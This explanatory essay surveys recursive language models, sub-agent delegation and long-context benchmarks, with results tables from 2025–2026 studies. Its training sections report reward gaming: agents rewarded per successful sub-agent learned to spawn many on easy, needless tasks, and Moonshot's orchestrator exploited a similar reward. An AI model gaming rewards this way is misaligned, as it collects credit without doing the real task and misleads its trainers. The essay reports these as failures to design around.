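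To find out what had gone wrong, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a value from deep inside the computation always equaled the final answer. The full-record version got every answer right on problems like those in training. When the researchers removed this match, its accuracy fell to 7.0 percent, and 92.7 percent of its answers were copies of the planted value. The recursive version had no access to that value when it gave the answer, so it had to learn the actual calculation, and it scored 87.3 percent.

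The full-record version could represent the right rule but learned a simpler one that happened to fit. Longer windows wouldn't prevent this, since they give a model more text in which to find such coincidences. However, these were small models trained from scratch on artificial problems, and a large model with broad training may be less prone to crude shortcuts.

The advantage also depends on each subtask being solvable from its own text. An arithmetic expression or a Go position meets this condition, but the Flappy Bird clone in Yan's example doesn't, because the right jump height depends on the gaps that another agent is drawing. Hiding that agent's work removes information the model needs. Much of the disagreement between Yan's first essay and the case for bounded calls is about which of these examples real work resembles more.

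### Where the formal argument stops

Theorem 1 applies to long reasoning, not to long inputs. It requires a context at least as long as the input, and Yang and colleagues say that recursion can't make a context shorter than the text a call has to read. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the collections of 1,000 documents that were too big for GPT-5. Recursive language models deal with such inputs by keeping them outside the context and reading them in parts.

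The total work can also be enormous even when the active context is short. In the million-step example, the stack may grow to about a million contexts, each with its own copy of the input. If the input has 1,000 tokens, the global space can reach about a billion tokens, a thousand times the length of the single chain. The number of calls can be far larger, because different branches repeat the same queries about earlier steps. The proof's upper bound on the number of calls grows like 4ᵀ, where *T* is the number of steps, and for a million steps 4ᵀ has more than 600,000 digits.

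This is an extreme form of the problem that a commenter noticed in HCH, where copies of Hugh might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Memoisation fixes this by storing each answer so that later calls can look it up. It brings the total down to a fixed power of *T*, but it requires a shared memory that basic recursion doesn't include.

A real system may also fail to make any progress. *LCM* (2026) describes how an agent can pass its whole task to a sub-agent, which passes it to another, and so on without any of them doing any work. Under *LCM*'s rule, a sub-agent must declare before delegating which part of the task it will hand over and which it will do itself, so the task shrinks at every level. Capping the depth of delegation is simpler, but a system with a fixed cap is no more powerful than summarisation in the sense of the theorems.

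Finally, the theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists, but not that a model will find it. The proof starts with a machine that already solves the problem and builds its rule table into the model. The subtasks are questions like what cell 37 contained at a certain step, which give no insight into the problem. In the experiments, too, the decomposition came from a known algorithm. Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still doubt that a series of one-day tasks could take a person from no calculus to general relativity, because the hard part is discovering the method. Cui and colleagues likewise warn that proving a function computable doesn't show that a model can learn it or use it reliably.

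### The reply that a million tokens is enough

People who favour long contexts can accept all the theorems and answer that few real tasks are that long. Anthropic made the practical case in its March 2026 announcement, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. A million tokens can hold an entire codebase, thousands of pages of contracts, or the full record of a long agent run. The company says the summarising and clearing of context that such work used to require are "no longer needed".

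The announcement quotes several customers. Devin's code-review agent used to receive large changes in pieces, which made it miss connections between files. Its developers report better reviews now that it reads each change whole. Another customer raised its agent's context from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that it used fewer tokens overall. A third reports 15 percent fewer compactions, so most still happened. The vendor chose these testimonials for a product launch, but they describe a real drawback of splitting work, one that the theorems leave out.

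The worked example also partly supports this reply, because a million-token chain nearly fits in a million-token window. The exponential gap matters only for much longer computations, and many of those are mechanical enough for ordinary software. Wei and colleagues note that a conventional solver handles satisfiability problems efficiently. A model that can run Python doesn't have to simulate a billion steps in text at all.

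The formal argument is therefore most relevant to work that is too long for one window, needs judgment at too many points for a program to do it, and can be split into subtasks that make sense by themselves. Large software projects may be the best candidates, and the companies that build coding agents still support delegation. *Spine* (2026), which appeared seven months after Anthropic's announcement, reports that both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can start sub-agents with their own contexts. It also notes that finer splitting requires more runs and messages, and can make agents reprocess shared material. It proposes marking where each subtask begins and ends whether or not a separate agent does the work, so that a system can have clear boundaries without making a new call at each one.

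## A third view: models that decide for themselves how to split the work

The theorem on call and return shows that a long computation can fit into short contexts, but someone still has to find a good way to divide each problem. In most scaffolds, a developer decides this in advance. People who hold a third view agree that work needs dividing but want the model to choose how. Prime Intellect, which researches such systems, argues that letting the model choose is closer to Sutton's bitter lesson than other ways of keeping a context short. It expects "the next major breakthrough" to come from teaching models to manage their own context by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

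Much of this work builds on the recursive language model (RLM), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 and tested more fully in a May 2026 revision. Despite the name, an RLM is a scaffold around an ordinary model.

### How a recursive language model works

Suppose a shop wants to know how many of its 10,000 customer messages complain about late delivery. It sends an RLM one long prompt, with the question followed by the messages.

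The software stores this whole prompt as a variable in a Python session, which can run code and keep variables from one step to the next, instead of putting it into the model's context. It also adds a function that sends any piece of text to a model and returns the reply. The main model, or root, gets only a short description of the prompt, including the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for reaching the rest.

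The root works by writing code. It might start by printing a few hundred characters from the middle of the messages to see how they are laid out. The software runs this code, then adds the code and a shortened version of the printed output to the root's context. On its next turn, the root might write a loop that cuts the messages into 100 batches, asks a model to count the relevant complaints in each batch, and saves the 100 replies in a list. Neither the batches nor the replies enter the root's context unless it prints them. The root can look at a few replies, repeat a call that went wrong, and add up the counts. When it stores the total in a variable named "Final", the software stops and returns the total.

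Shortening the printed output keeps the root's context small. If each turn adds at most 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's window has room for 136 turns, and a single turn can start thousands of calls.

The scaffold also has a setting for recursion depth. At depth 0, the root can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, which answer directly. At depth 2 and above, the models it calls are themselves RLMs, which have their own Python sessions and can make further calls.

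### How it differs from ordinary sub-agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code can also run code and start sub-agents, but Zhang and colleagues point to three design choices that these agents usually lack.

An RLM keeps the user's prompt outside the context. An ordinary agent starts with the prompt in its context, so if the prompt is too long, the agent has to drop or summarise some of it before starting work. The root of an RLM starts instead with a variable that stands for the prompt, much as Ought's workers got a pointer to a book.

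An RLM can also build its answer in a variable, where the root joins pieces that other calls have written. This helps if the answer is a list of every matching pair in a large file, because an ordinary agent writes its final answer token by token and can't write one longer than its window.

Zhang and colleagues think the most important design choice may be letting code make the model calls. An ordinary agent writes out each request to a sub-agent, which is practical for a few tasks but not for the 499,500 comparisons between all pairs of 1,000 records. A program can request all of them in a few lines with a nested loop.

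The root model still gets a lot of human advice. GPT-5's instructions include examples of how to split a text and strongly encourage it to call other models. Such examples raised its OOLONG scores even when they came from unrelated tasks. Qwen3-Coder, the large open model in the study, needed an extra warning against making too many calls. Without it, the model made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

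### Results with GPT-5

The main tests used GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of program code. In BrowseComp-Plus, the test with collections of 1,000 documents, each answer requires evidence from several documents. The other two are OOLONG, the labelling test, and OOLONG-Pairs, its pair-finding variant. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in US cents where Zhang and colleagues report it.

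| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 (13¢) | 0.0 | 44.0 (14¢) | 0.1 (16¢) |
| Compaction | 58.0 (131¢) | 70.5 (57¢) | 46.0 (13¢) | 0.1 (13¢) |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 (18¢) | 88.0 (44¢) | 36.0 (37¢) | 43.9 (69¢) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 (11¢) | 91.3 (99¢) | 56.0 (43¢) | 58.0 (33¢) |
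| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 (15¢) | 92.0 (51¢) | 58.0 (51¢) | 76.0 (39¢) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

These results are for 2025 models. GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1 (run inside Claude Code) are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the table can't show how much an RLM would add to a current model.

Some of the comparisons are also easier for the RLM to win than others. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in its window, and some CodeQA inputs didn't fit either. The compaction agent used GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, to write its summaries because GPT-5 would have cost too much. OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs are fairer tests of GPT-5 alone, since their inputs fit easily. With depth 1, the RLM scored 12 points higher than GPT-5 alone on OOLONG and almost 58 points higher on OOLONG-Pairs.

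The RLM's cost varied widely between questions. Its median run was cheaper than GPT-5's, but a few runs in which it struggled to find an answer pushed its average higher. On BrowseComp-Plus it cost $0.99 per question, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75. The RLM could cost less because the root used code to search for likely documents and sent only those to other models.

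OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, competes strongly with the RLM. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 0.0 with the documents in its prompt and 94.0 with the same documents in a file, which is higher than the RLM scored at any depth. On CodeQA, it scored two points more than the RLM at depth 1 and two points less than the RLM's 66.0 at depth 2. The RLM at depth 1 scored higher than OpenCode only on the two OOLONG tests, where the answer depends on almost every entry.

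### What storage adds and what recursion adds

An RLM at depth 0 keeps the text outside the model but makes no calls to other models, so it shows the effect of storage without recursion. For GPT-5, storage accounts for most of the gain on the search tasks. It raised the CodeQA score from 24 to 58 and the BrowseComp-Plus score from 0 to 88. Adding calls to other models raised the CodeQA score by only about four points, or two of its 50 questions, and the BrowseComp-Plus score by about three.

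On OOLONG, storage alone lowered GPT-5's score from 44 to 36, and adding calls to other models raised it to 56. Code can search a file for a name, but it can't reliably tell whether a question is about a place or a person. Without other models to classify the questions, the root model tends to rely on keywords.

The OOLONG-Pairs results are harder to interpret. GPT-5 went from 0.1 to 43.9 without making any calls, probably because once the root has even rough labels for the entries, ordinary code can check every pair and list the matches. The quadratic part of the work then needs no further judgment from a model. OpenCode could also run code on a stored file, yet it scored only 4.8, perhaps because it had to write out the long list of pairs itself. Deeper recursion raised the RLM's score further, to 58.0, 65.5 and then 76.0. This is the study's best evidence for recursion, though the test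 has only 20 questions.

Qwen3-Coder did not benefit in the same way. Its OOLONG score rose from 43.5 to 48.0 when it could call ordinary models, but was only 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3. It did best on CodeQA with no calls, but depth 2 raised its BrowseComp-Plus score from about 45 to 68. Zhang and colleagues blame the weaker results on its many syntax errors, since each extra level adds code that can fail and pass a bad result to the level above.

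At Apple, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues reran three of the tests with the same two root models (*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, 2026). The table shows how many points the RLM gained or lost from being able to call other models in the original study and the rerun.

| Effect of calls, in points | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, rerun | Qwen3-Coder, original | Qwen3-Coder, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
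| CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the effect changed direction between the studies for both models, so it is probably mostly noise. The effect on OOLONG was positive all four times, but its size for GPT-5 ranged from 2.5 to 20 points. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason RLMs work, and the original figures for search tasks also support this conclusion. They didn't rerun OOLONG-Pairs, where recursion had helped most.

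On texts shorter than 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than a plain model reading the text directly. Across a wider range of tasks, the RLM helped more with code and structured data than with dialogues and documents, which the model has to understand as a whole.

### Choosing among several attempts

Alizadeh and colleagues propose an alternative called self-reflective program search. The model makes eight separate attempts to answer the question by writing code, and the software keeps those that reached the most common answer. To choose among them, the software adds up the logarithms of the model's stated confidence at each step, multiplies the sum by the attempt's length in tokens, and picks the attempt whose score is closest to zero. An attempt with three steps at 90 percent confidence and 1,000 tokens scores about −316. One with three steps at 99 percent and 2,000 tokens scores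 about −60, so the software picks it even though it is twice as long.

With GPT-5 and no calls to other models, this method scored 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG. In the same rerun, the RLM with calls scored 59.5, 86.0 and 53.0. Both had the same time limit, but this method ran eight attempts in parallel, so it could use far more computation than the RLM's single attempt. Part of its advantage may come from trying eight times and taking a vote. Adding calls to the search lowered its scores on the first two tests but raised its OOLONG score to 65.5, which again suggests that calls help most when every entry needs judgment.

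Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, instead used sub-agents that can each use files, run code and make plans. The parent agent writes a program that starts them. With GPT-5, the score on a broader set of OOLONG questions rose from 71.75 percent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to 81.36 percent for this system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 89.77 percent with the same design. The 199 questions included inputs of up to four million tokens. This is further evidence that delegation helps with counting and aggregation, although the system differs from Codex in more than whether the agent delegates.

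### A reproduction with other models

In March 2026, Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* tested RLMs with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Each condition had 20 questions, and the OOLONG inputs were up to about 65,000 tokens long. The table gives the scores. Its simple task is a search for one hidden number.

| Model and task | Model alone | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
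| DeepSeek, hidden number | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi, hidden number | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang found that in an early OOLONG run that scored 0 out of 20, DeepSeek had worked out the answers but written long explanations where the test required a fixed format. Its rise to 42.1 therefore doesn't show that the RLM helped it understand the text. Kimi answered well by itself and lost more than 26 points in the RLM, sometimes because it returned a line of Python instead of the answer.

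The simple task shows how much time an RLM can waste when the model could just read the text. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one of the deeper runs, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text. It ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable.

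Twenty questions are too few to measure the losses precisely, and formatting mistakes account for some of them. But the results show that a model may handle long texts well and still be bad at running an RLM. Wang concludes that developers should train models specifically to run RLMs.

### Training a model to delegate

Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They ran the much larger Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 unrelated tasks, discarded the runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, and trained the small model to imitate about 1,000 of the rest. They trained it only on the root's turns, reasoning that answering a sub-call is much like answering any other question. They also had to correct the examples, because Qwen3-Coder had misused the format for final answers in 16 percent of its turns. The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B,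 scored a median of 28 percent higher than the original Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold and ran more than three times as fast.

In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce particular instances of a text hidden in a long document. Training used documents of up to 64,000 tokens with two hidden instances, but the improvement carried over to documents of up to a million tokens with eight. A longer document may just make the same loop run more times, and each call can still receive a piece of the same size.

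This fits a September 2026 finding by Yang and colleagues that small transformers using call and return, without a Python session, stay fairly accurate on problems much longer than those in training. They also prove that if a model sees only a subproblem and solves it correctly in training, it will solve it correctly inside any larger problem. The proof doesn't cover new subproblems, and the recursive model did lose accuracy on the longest tests, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

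In these tests the software decided what the model could see. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, left more of this to the model. Their agents can start copies of themselves, which can start further copies, and reinforcement learning trains every copy in the resulting tree. An agent's reward is

*R* = *s* + *λ* × (average success of its sub-agents)

where *s* is its own success, from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. If *λ* is 0.4, an agent that solves its task and has three of its four sub-agents succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3.

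It matters that the bonus depends on the sub-agents' average success, because when the researchers rewarded the number of successful sub-agents instead, the agents learned to start many of them on easy, unnecessary tasks. Twenty such successes would earn a bonus of 8, far more than the reward for solving the actual problem. Training slowed and the success rate collapsed.

The table compares these agents with single agents trained on the same tasks. The crafting game requires making an item from ingredients that the agent may have to make first, OOLONG-Real has questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive requires web research. Times are averages over tasks that both kinds of agent solved at least partly.

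| Test | Single agent's score | Recursive agent's score | Single agent's time | Recursive agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, all levels | 73 | 96 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Crafting, hard | 20 | 88 | 180 s | 73 s |
| OOLONG-Real | 20 | 32 | 13 s | 175 s |
| DeepDive | 24 | 40 | 13 s | 233 s |

The crafting result is the most interesting because the single agent's 256,000-token window was large enough for every task in the test. Both kinds of agent had trained only on medium tasks, but the recursive one did much better on hard ones. Part of its success may come from doing more work, since it took nearly three times as many steps on the hard tasks that both solved. It still finished sooner because it ran most of its sub-agents in parallel. In DeepDive, where each search usually depends on the one before, it ran only 1.6 percent of its sub-agents in parallel and was about 18 times slower.

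OOLONG-Real is a weaker test of long contexts. The single agent had trained with a limit of 32,000 tokens on documents of at least 55,000 tokens, so it had learned to search for keywords instead of reading. The limit also affected the recursive agent, which for a while in training printed the whole document into the root's context and ran out of room, before it went back to sending pieces to sub-agents.

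### How much of the splitting the model invents

In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund tested a simpler scaffold in October 2026. The model has only two tools, one that reads a chosen part of the document and one that starts a copy of the model on a subtask. Each copy has a context window of 8,000 tokens.

Untrained models used these tools badly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the whole document after being told it wouldn't fit. At other times they passed the question to a sub-agent unchanged, which is how HCH fails if every Hugh just passes his question on. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document more sensibly but started so many sub-agents that 100 questions used up $300 of credit, and it still overcounted.

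Sandlund then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on artificial examples of good delegation. For tasks where order doesn't matter, such as counting, an agent splits its part of the document in half and gives each half to a sub-agent, which does the same until the parts are small enough to read. Each sub-agent then returns its count to the agent that called it. For tasks where order matters, each agent reads one part, updates a running record and passes the record to the next agent, like the workers in Ought's chain. An agent also reads a little past the end of its part if an entry continues there.

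The table compares the trained model with GPT-5.4, which received the whole document in a million-token context window. Scores are out of 100, based on 30 OOLONG questions at each length.

| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole document | Trained model, 8,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| 40,000 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| 80,000 | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| 160,000 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| 320,000 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

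Sandlund describes the two as equally strong beyond 40,000 tokens. That is roughly right. GPT-5.4 was nine points ahead at 160,000, but 30 questions are too few to establish a difference of that size. This is a good result for a small model trained only on documents of up to 14,000 tokens. But the model's own way of summarising could fail badly. On a task that asks for the most common words in a text, its accuracy fell from 100 percent at 10,000 tokens to 18 percent at 320,000, because the sub-agents passed on incomplete results.

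The trained model chooses when to use each strategy and can combine them, but Sandlund designed the strategies. This moves human knowledge from the scaffold into the training examples, which Sutton probably wouldn't consider much of an improvement. Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning, which might have found other strategies, but it converged on simpler methods that performed worse. Gandhi and colleagues come closer to what Sutton wants, since their agents learned from rewards how deeply to delegate. The agents delegated more deeply as crafting tasks got harder, but on OOLONG-Real they nearly always used a single layer of sub-agents.

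*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) notes that most training of this kind still allows only one layer of delegation, often with fixed or restricted workers. The paper trains one model to divide tasks, solve them and judge the results. It presents evidence that each of these skills needs its own training signal, so a model that is good at solving problems won't necessarily learn to divide them well.

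None of these studies ran an RLM on a model released since mid-2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may need less help delegating, or they may read long texts better and so have less need to delegate.

### Delegation in commercial models

Some AI companies already train their models to start sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, found only one industrial system, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, whose developer openly described using reinforcement learning for this. According to Kimi's launch post, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents without predefined roles or workflow. Training changed only the main agent, or orchestrator, not the sub-agents.

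The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot initially rewarded it for starting sub-agents. It could exploit this reward by starting many sub-agents needlessly, much as Gandhi and colleagues found, so Moonshot also rewarded it when the sub-agents finished their tasks. Both rewards shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

Moonshot also measured work in a way that favours useful parallelism. At each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes two steps and ten sub-agents take 30 each, the stage counts as 32 steps, although the system has done 302. Adding sub-agents improves this measure only if the slowest one then needs fewer steps. The company reports that broad web searches ran up to 4.5 times faster than with a single agent, though the total amount of computation may well have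 increased. The later K2.6 can use up to 300 sub-agents.

OpenAI has published less about its methods. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported in July that the new "ultra" mode of GPT-5.6 Sol delegates work to other models. Vaughan (2026), in *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta*, quotes a description of ultra's sub-agents as "trained to cooperate" and says that ultra starts them without the user asking. By default it runs four agents at once. AlgeriaTech reports that ultra raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8 to 91.9 percent. Four agents can use far more tokens than one, so the higher score doesn't show that dividing the work was better than letting one agent think for longer.

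OpenAI has also delegated work on a far larger scale. Sandlund notes that it used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. He thinks Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI probably train their models for multi-agent work too, since they all advertise it.

Users can still decide how to split the work and leave the model to carry out the delegation. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra includes an example in which the developer asks for two sub-agents, gives each one set of release notes, and tells the main agent to wait for both and combine their findings.

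## How much of a long context models can use, 2024 to 2026

There is less need to split work into bounded calls if a model can read a million tokens as reliably as a thousand. By late 2026 the best model could find a particular passage almost anywhere in a million-token text. Models were less reliable at following a chain of connections through a text of that length. The published results for tasks that depend on nearly every line, such as counting, are older and worse.

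### The growth of context windows

The dates for 2023 and 2024 in this table come from a timeline by Latent Space.

| Date | Model | Advertised window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 million |
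| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million |
| May 2026 | SubQ | 12 million |
| July 2026 | Protea | 10 million |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | 4 million |

In early 2024 a window of 128,000 tokens was exceptional, according to AI Central's *The million token models*. Two years later Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta all offered million-token windows. The programmer Simon Willison dates Anthropic's first to 2025, and Google Cloud lists the same limit for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026.

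The typical window at a leading company therefore grew about eightfold. The longest window barely grew, because Google already offered two million tokens in May 2024. Meta's Llama 4 Scout is nominally an exception, but AI Central reports that the model's recall seems to get worse beyond one million tokens in independent tests. According to SoylentNews, a major reason the big companies stopped at a million is that the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the context length.

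Start-ups now advertise most of the longest windows. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) covers the launch of Protea, which its maker recommends for whole codebases and years of clinical trial data. Subquadratic started with a 12-million-token window in May 2026 and planned one of 50 million, but the model it launched in December has a window of four million. In 2024, Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* described a model that could take in 100 million tokens, or about 750 novels, but the model never appeared in public, according to daily.dev's *The context window has been shattered*.

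### Finding one sentence

For years, the needle test was the standard evidence that a model could use its context window. A tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the needle mentions a college classmate's tip to write every week, and the question is what writing advice the classmate gave. The question and the needle share most of their words, so the model can succeed by matching words.

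*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that some early long-context models failed even at this. By mid-2025 the leading models got nearly everything right, and Chroma complains that many people took this to mean long contexts were more or less solved.

A harder needle test called NoLiMa avoids using the same words in the question and the needle. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and make that connection amid a lot of other text. According to AI Central's *The Memory Problem*, 11 of 12 models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts.

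Chroma objects that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so the test mixes two abilities. This makes it harder to tell why a model gets a low score. It is less of a problem for measuring the drop in score from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, because each model is compared with itself and its knowledge about Helsinki is the same at both lengths.

### Context rot in the models of 2025

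To measure the effect of length alone, Chroma's researchers kept each task the same and changed only the amount of text around it. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The needle experiments used eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, and took 194,480 calls.

In every experiment, performance fell as inputs grew. It fell faster when the question and the needle had less in common. Adding one decoy, such as a sentence about the best writing tip from a college professor instead of a classmate, also lowered accuracy. Four decoys lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude models more often replied that they could find no answer.

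All 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order than when they formed readable essays, and Chroma offers no firm explanation. The needle's position made no notable difference. In 2023, Liu and colleagues at Stanford had found that models miss information in the middle of a context more often than at either end, and AI Central calls this "lost in the middle" effect durable. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Chroma did find a position effect in a different task.

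That task was to copy out a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, such as "apple", except for a single variant, such as "apples". A one-line program can do this without error, but every model got worse as the sequence grew, and models placed the odd word more accurately when it came early. Some models began writing unrelated text. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

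The experiment most relevant to splitting up work used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats. Chroma gave each model 306 questions, once with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model family did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason first helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. The history gave the dates, but the model answered that they were missing.

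Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a database that AI applications use to retrieve relevant passages, but it published its code, so anyone can repeat the tests. The larger problem is that the short form shows splitting under ideal conditions, because people who already knew the answers had marked the right 300 tokens. In real use, a search system or another model has to find them.

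*UNREAL* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives an idea of how often that search fails. Its method picks out passages using a model's own internal representations of a question. Ginsburg tested it on three billion tokens of Wikipedia, about 3,000 times the usual window and too much to use without some kind of selection. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, the method raised recall, the share of the needed evidence that a system finds, from 49.1 to 73.2 percent. On MuSiQue, which Tran and Kiela also used, it raised recall only from 8.8 to 14.4 percent. A bounded call can't use evidence it isn't given, so on questions like these most of the loss would occur during the search, before the model starts reading.

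Ginsburg also applied the method inside a single long context by removing distracting passages before the model answered. This raised accuracy on NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens from 1.0 to 24.83 percent. On LV-Eval, a set of long-context questions, the gain at 256,000 tokens was much smaller, from 49.97 to 54.66 percent. The method needs access to a model's internals, which in practice means an open model, so these results don't apply to GPT-6 Astra. They do show that some models still had severe context rot as of October 2026.

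AI Central reports that lengthening a context weakens a model's reasoning even when the model can access every token. If that still holds, a model could find all the clauses it needs in a 300-page contract but reason about them less well than if it had received them on one page.

### Telling similar passages apart

Most companies now report a test called multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times. For example, the conversation might contain eight poems about penguins among hundreds of other poems and stories, and the model has to reproduce the third penguin poem. Matching words can't identify the right poem because all eight requests match. A model that found all eight but chose one at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

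The table gives percentage scores for the eight-needle version, known as MRCR v2. The scores for the first three models come from Buntz (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, except the shorter-input score for Opus 4.6. That score and both Opus 4.7 scores come from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. The GPT-5.5 score comes from SoylentNews, and the last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

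| Model | Released | Shorter inputs | Near 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | – | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 77 (128,000) | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9 (256,000) | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 59.2 (256,000) | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | – | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 91.5 (256,000–512,000) | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100 (256,000–512,000) | 96.3 |

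The scores in the last column aren't strictly comparable. Google's is for inputs of one million tokens, while OpenAI's are for inputs from 512,000 tokens up, which should be somewhat easier. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. Some sources list Opus 4.6 at 78.3 instead of 76, probably because of different reasoning settings. These differences might change a score by a few points, perhaps more, but they can't explain a rise from about 20 percent to 96.

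In September 2025 Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better than choosing among the eight at random. A year later GPT-6 Astra made almost no mistakes. Progress was uneven. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored practically the same, and then Astra cut the shortfall from 26.2 points to 3.7. For this kind of retrieval, up to a million tokens, the usable context of at least one model now nearly matches its advertised window.

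The gap between the size of a model's window and how much of it the model can use can also widen again. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have the same window, but the MRCR score near a million tokens fell about 46 points from 78.3 between them. Opus 4.7 was better at most other things, including SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the score rose from 80.8 to 87.6 percent. Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't improve on MRCR either, if Subquadratic's comparison is right. eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* reproduces that comparison, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 23.

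This partly supports Dario Amodei's claim that context rot comes from how developers train models. A fall of that size between two neighbouring versions looks more like a result of training than a fixed limit of the technology. It also means that the next model won't necessarily handle long texts better than the last one.

It is less clear how much the fall mattered to users. MRCR depends on near-identical decoys, and few people give a model eight versions of one poem, though a lawyer looking for the third of eight amendments to a contract does face a similar task. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, quotes a customer whose own tests of research agents found Opus 4.7's long-context performance the most consistent of any model, but companies choose such quotes to promote their products.

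### Needles beyond a million tokens

Much of the evidence for windows of several million tokens comes from the easier kind of test. Subquadratic reported in May 2026 that SubQ found 92.1 percent of needles at 12 million tokens. That is impressive for a text of roughly nine million words, but lower than the near-perfect scores that leading models had reached by 2025 on ordinary needle tests within their own windows. SubQ also scored 83 on MRCR, nine points more than GPT-5.5. daily.dev cautions that the company ran its benchmarks only once.

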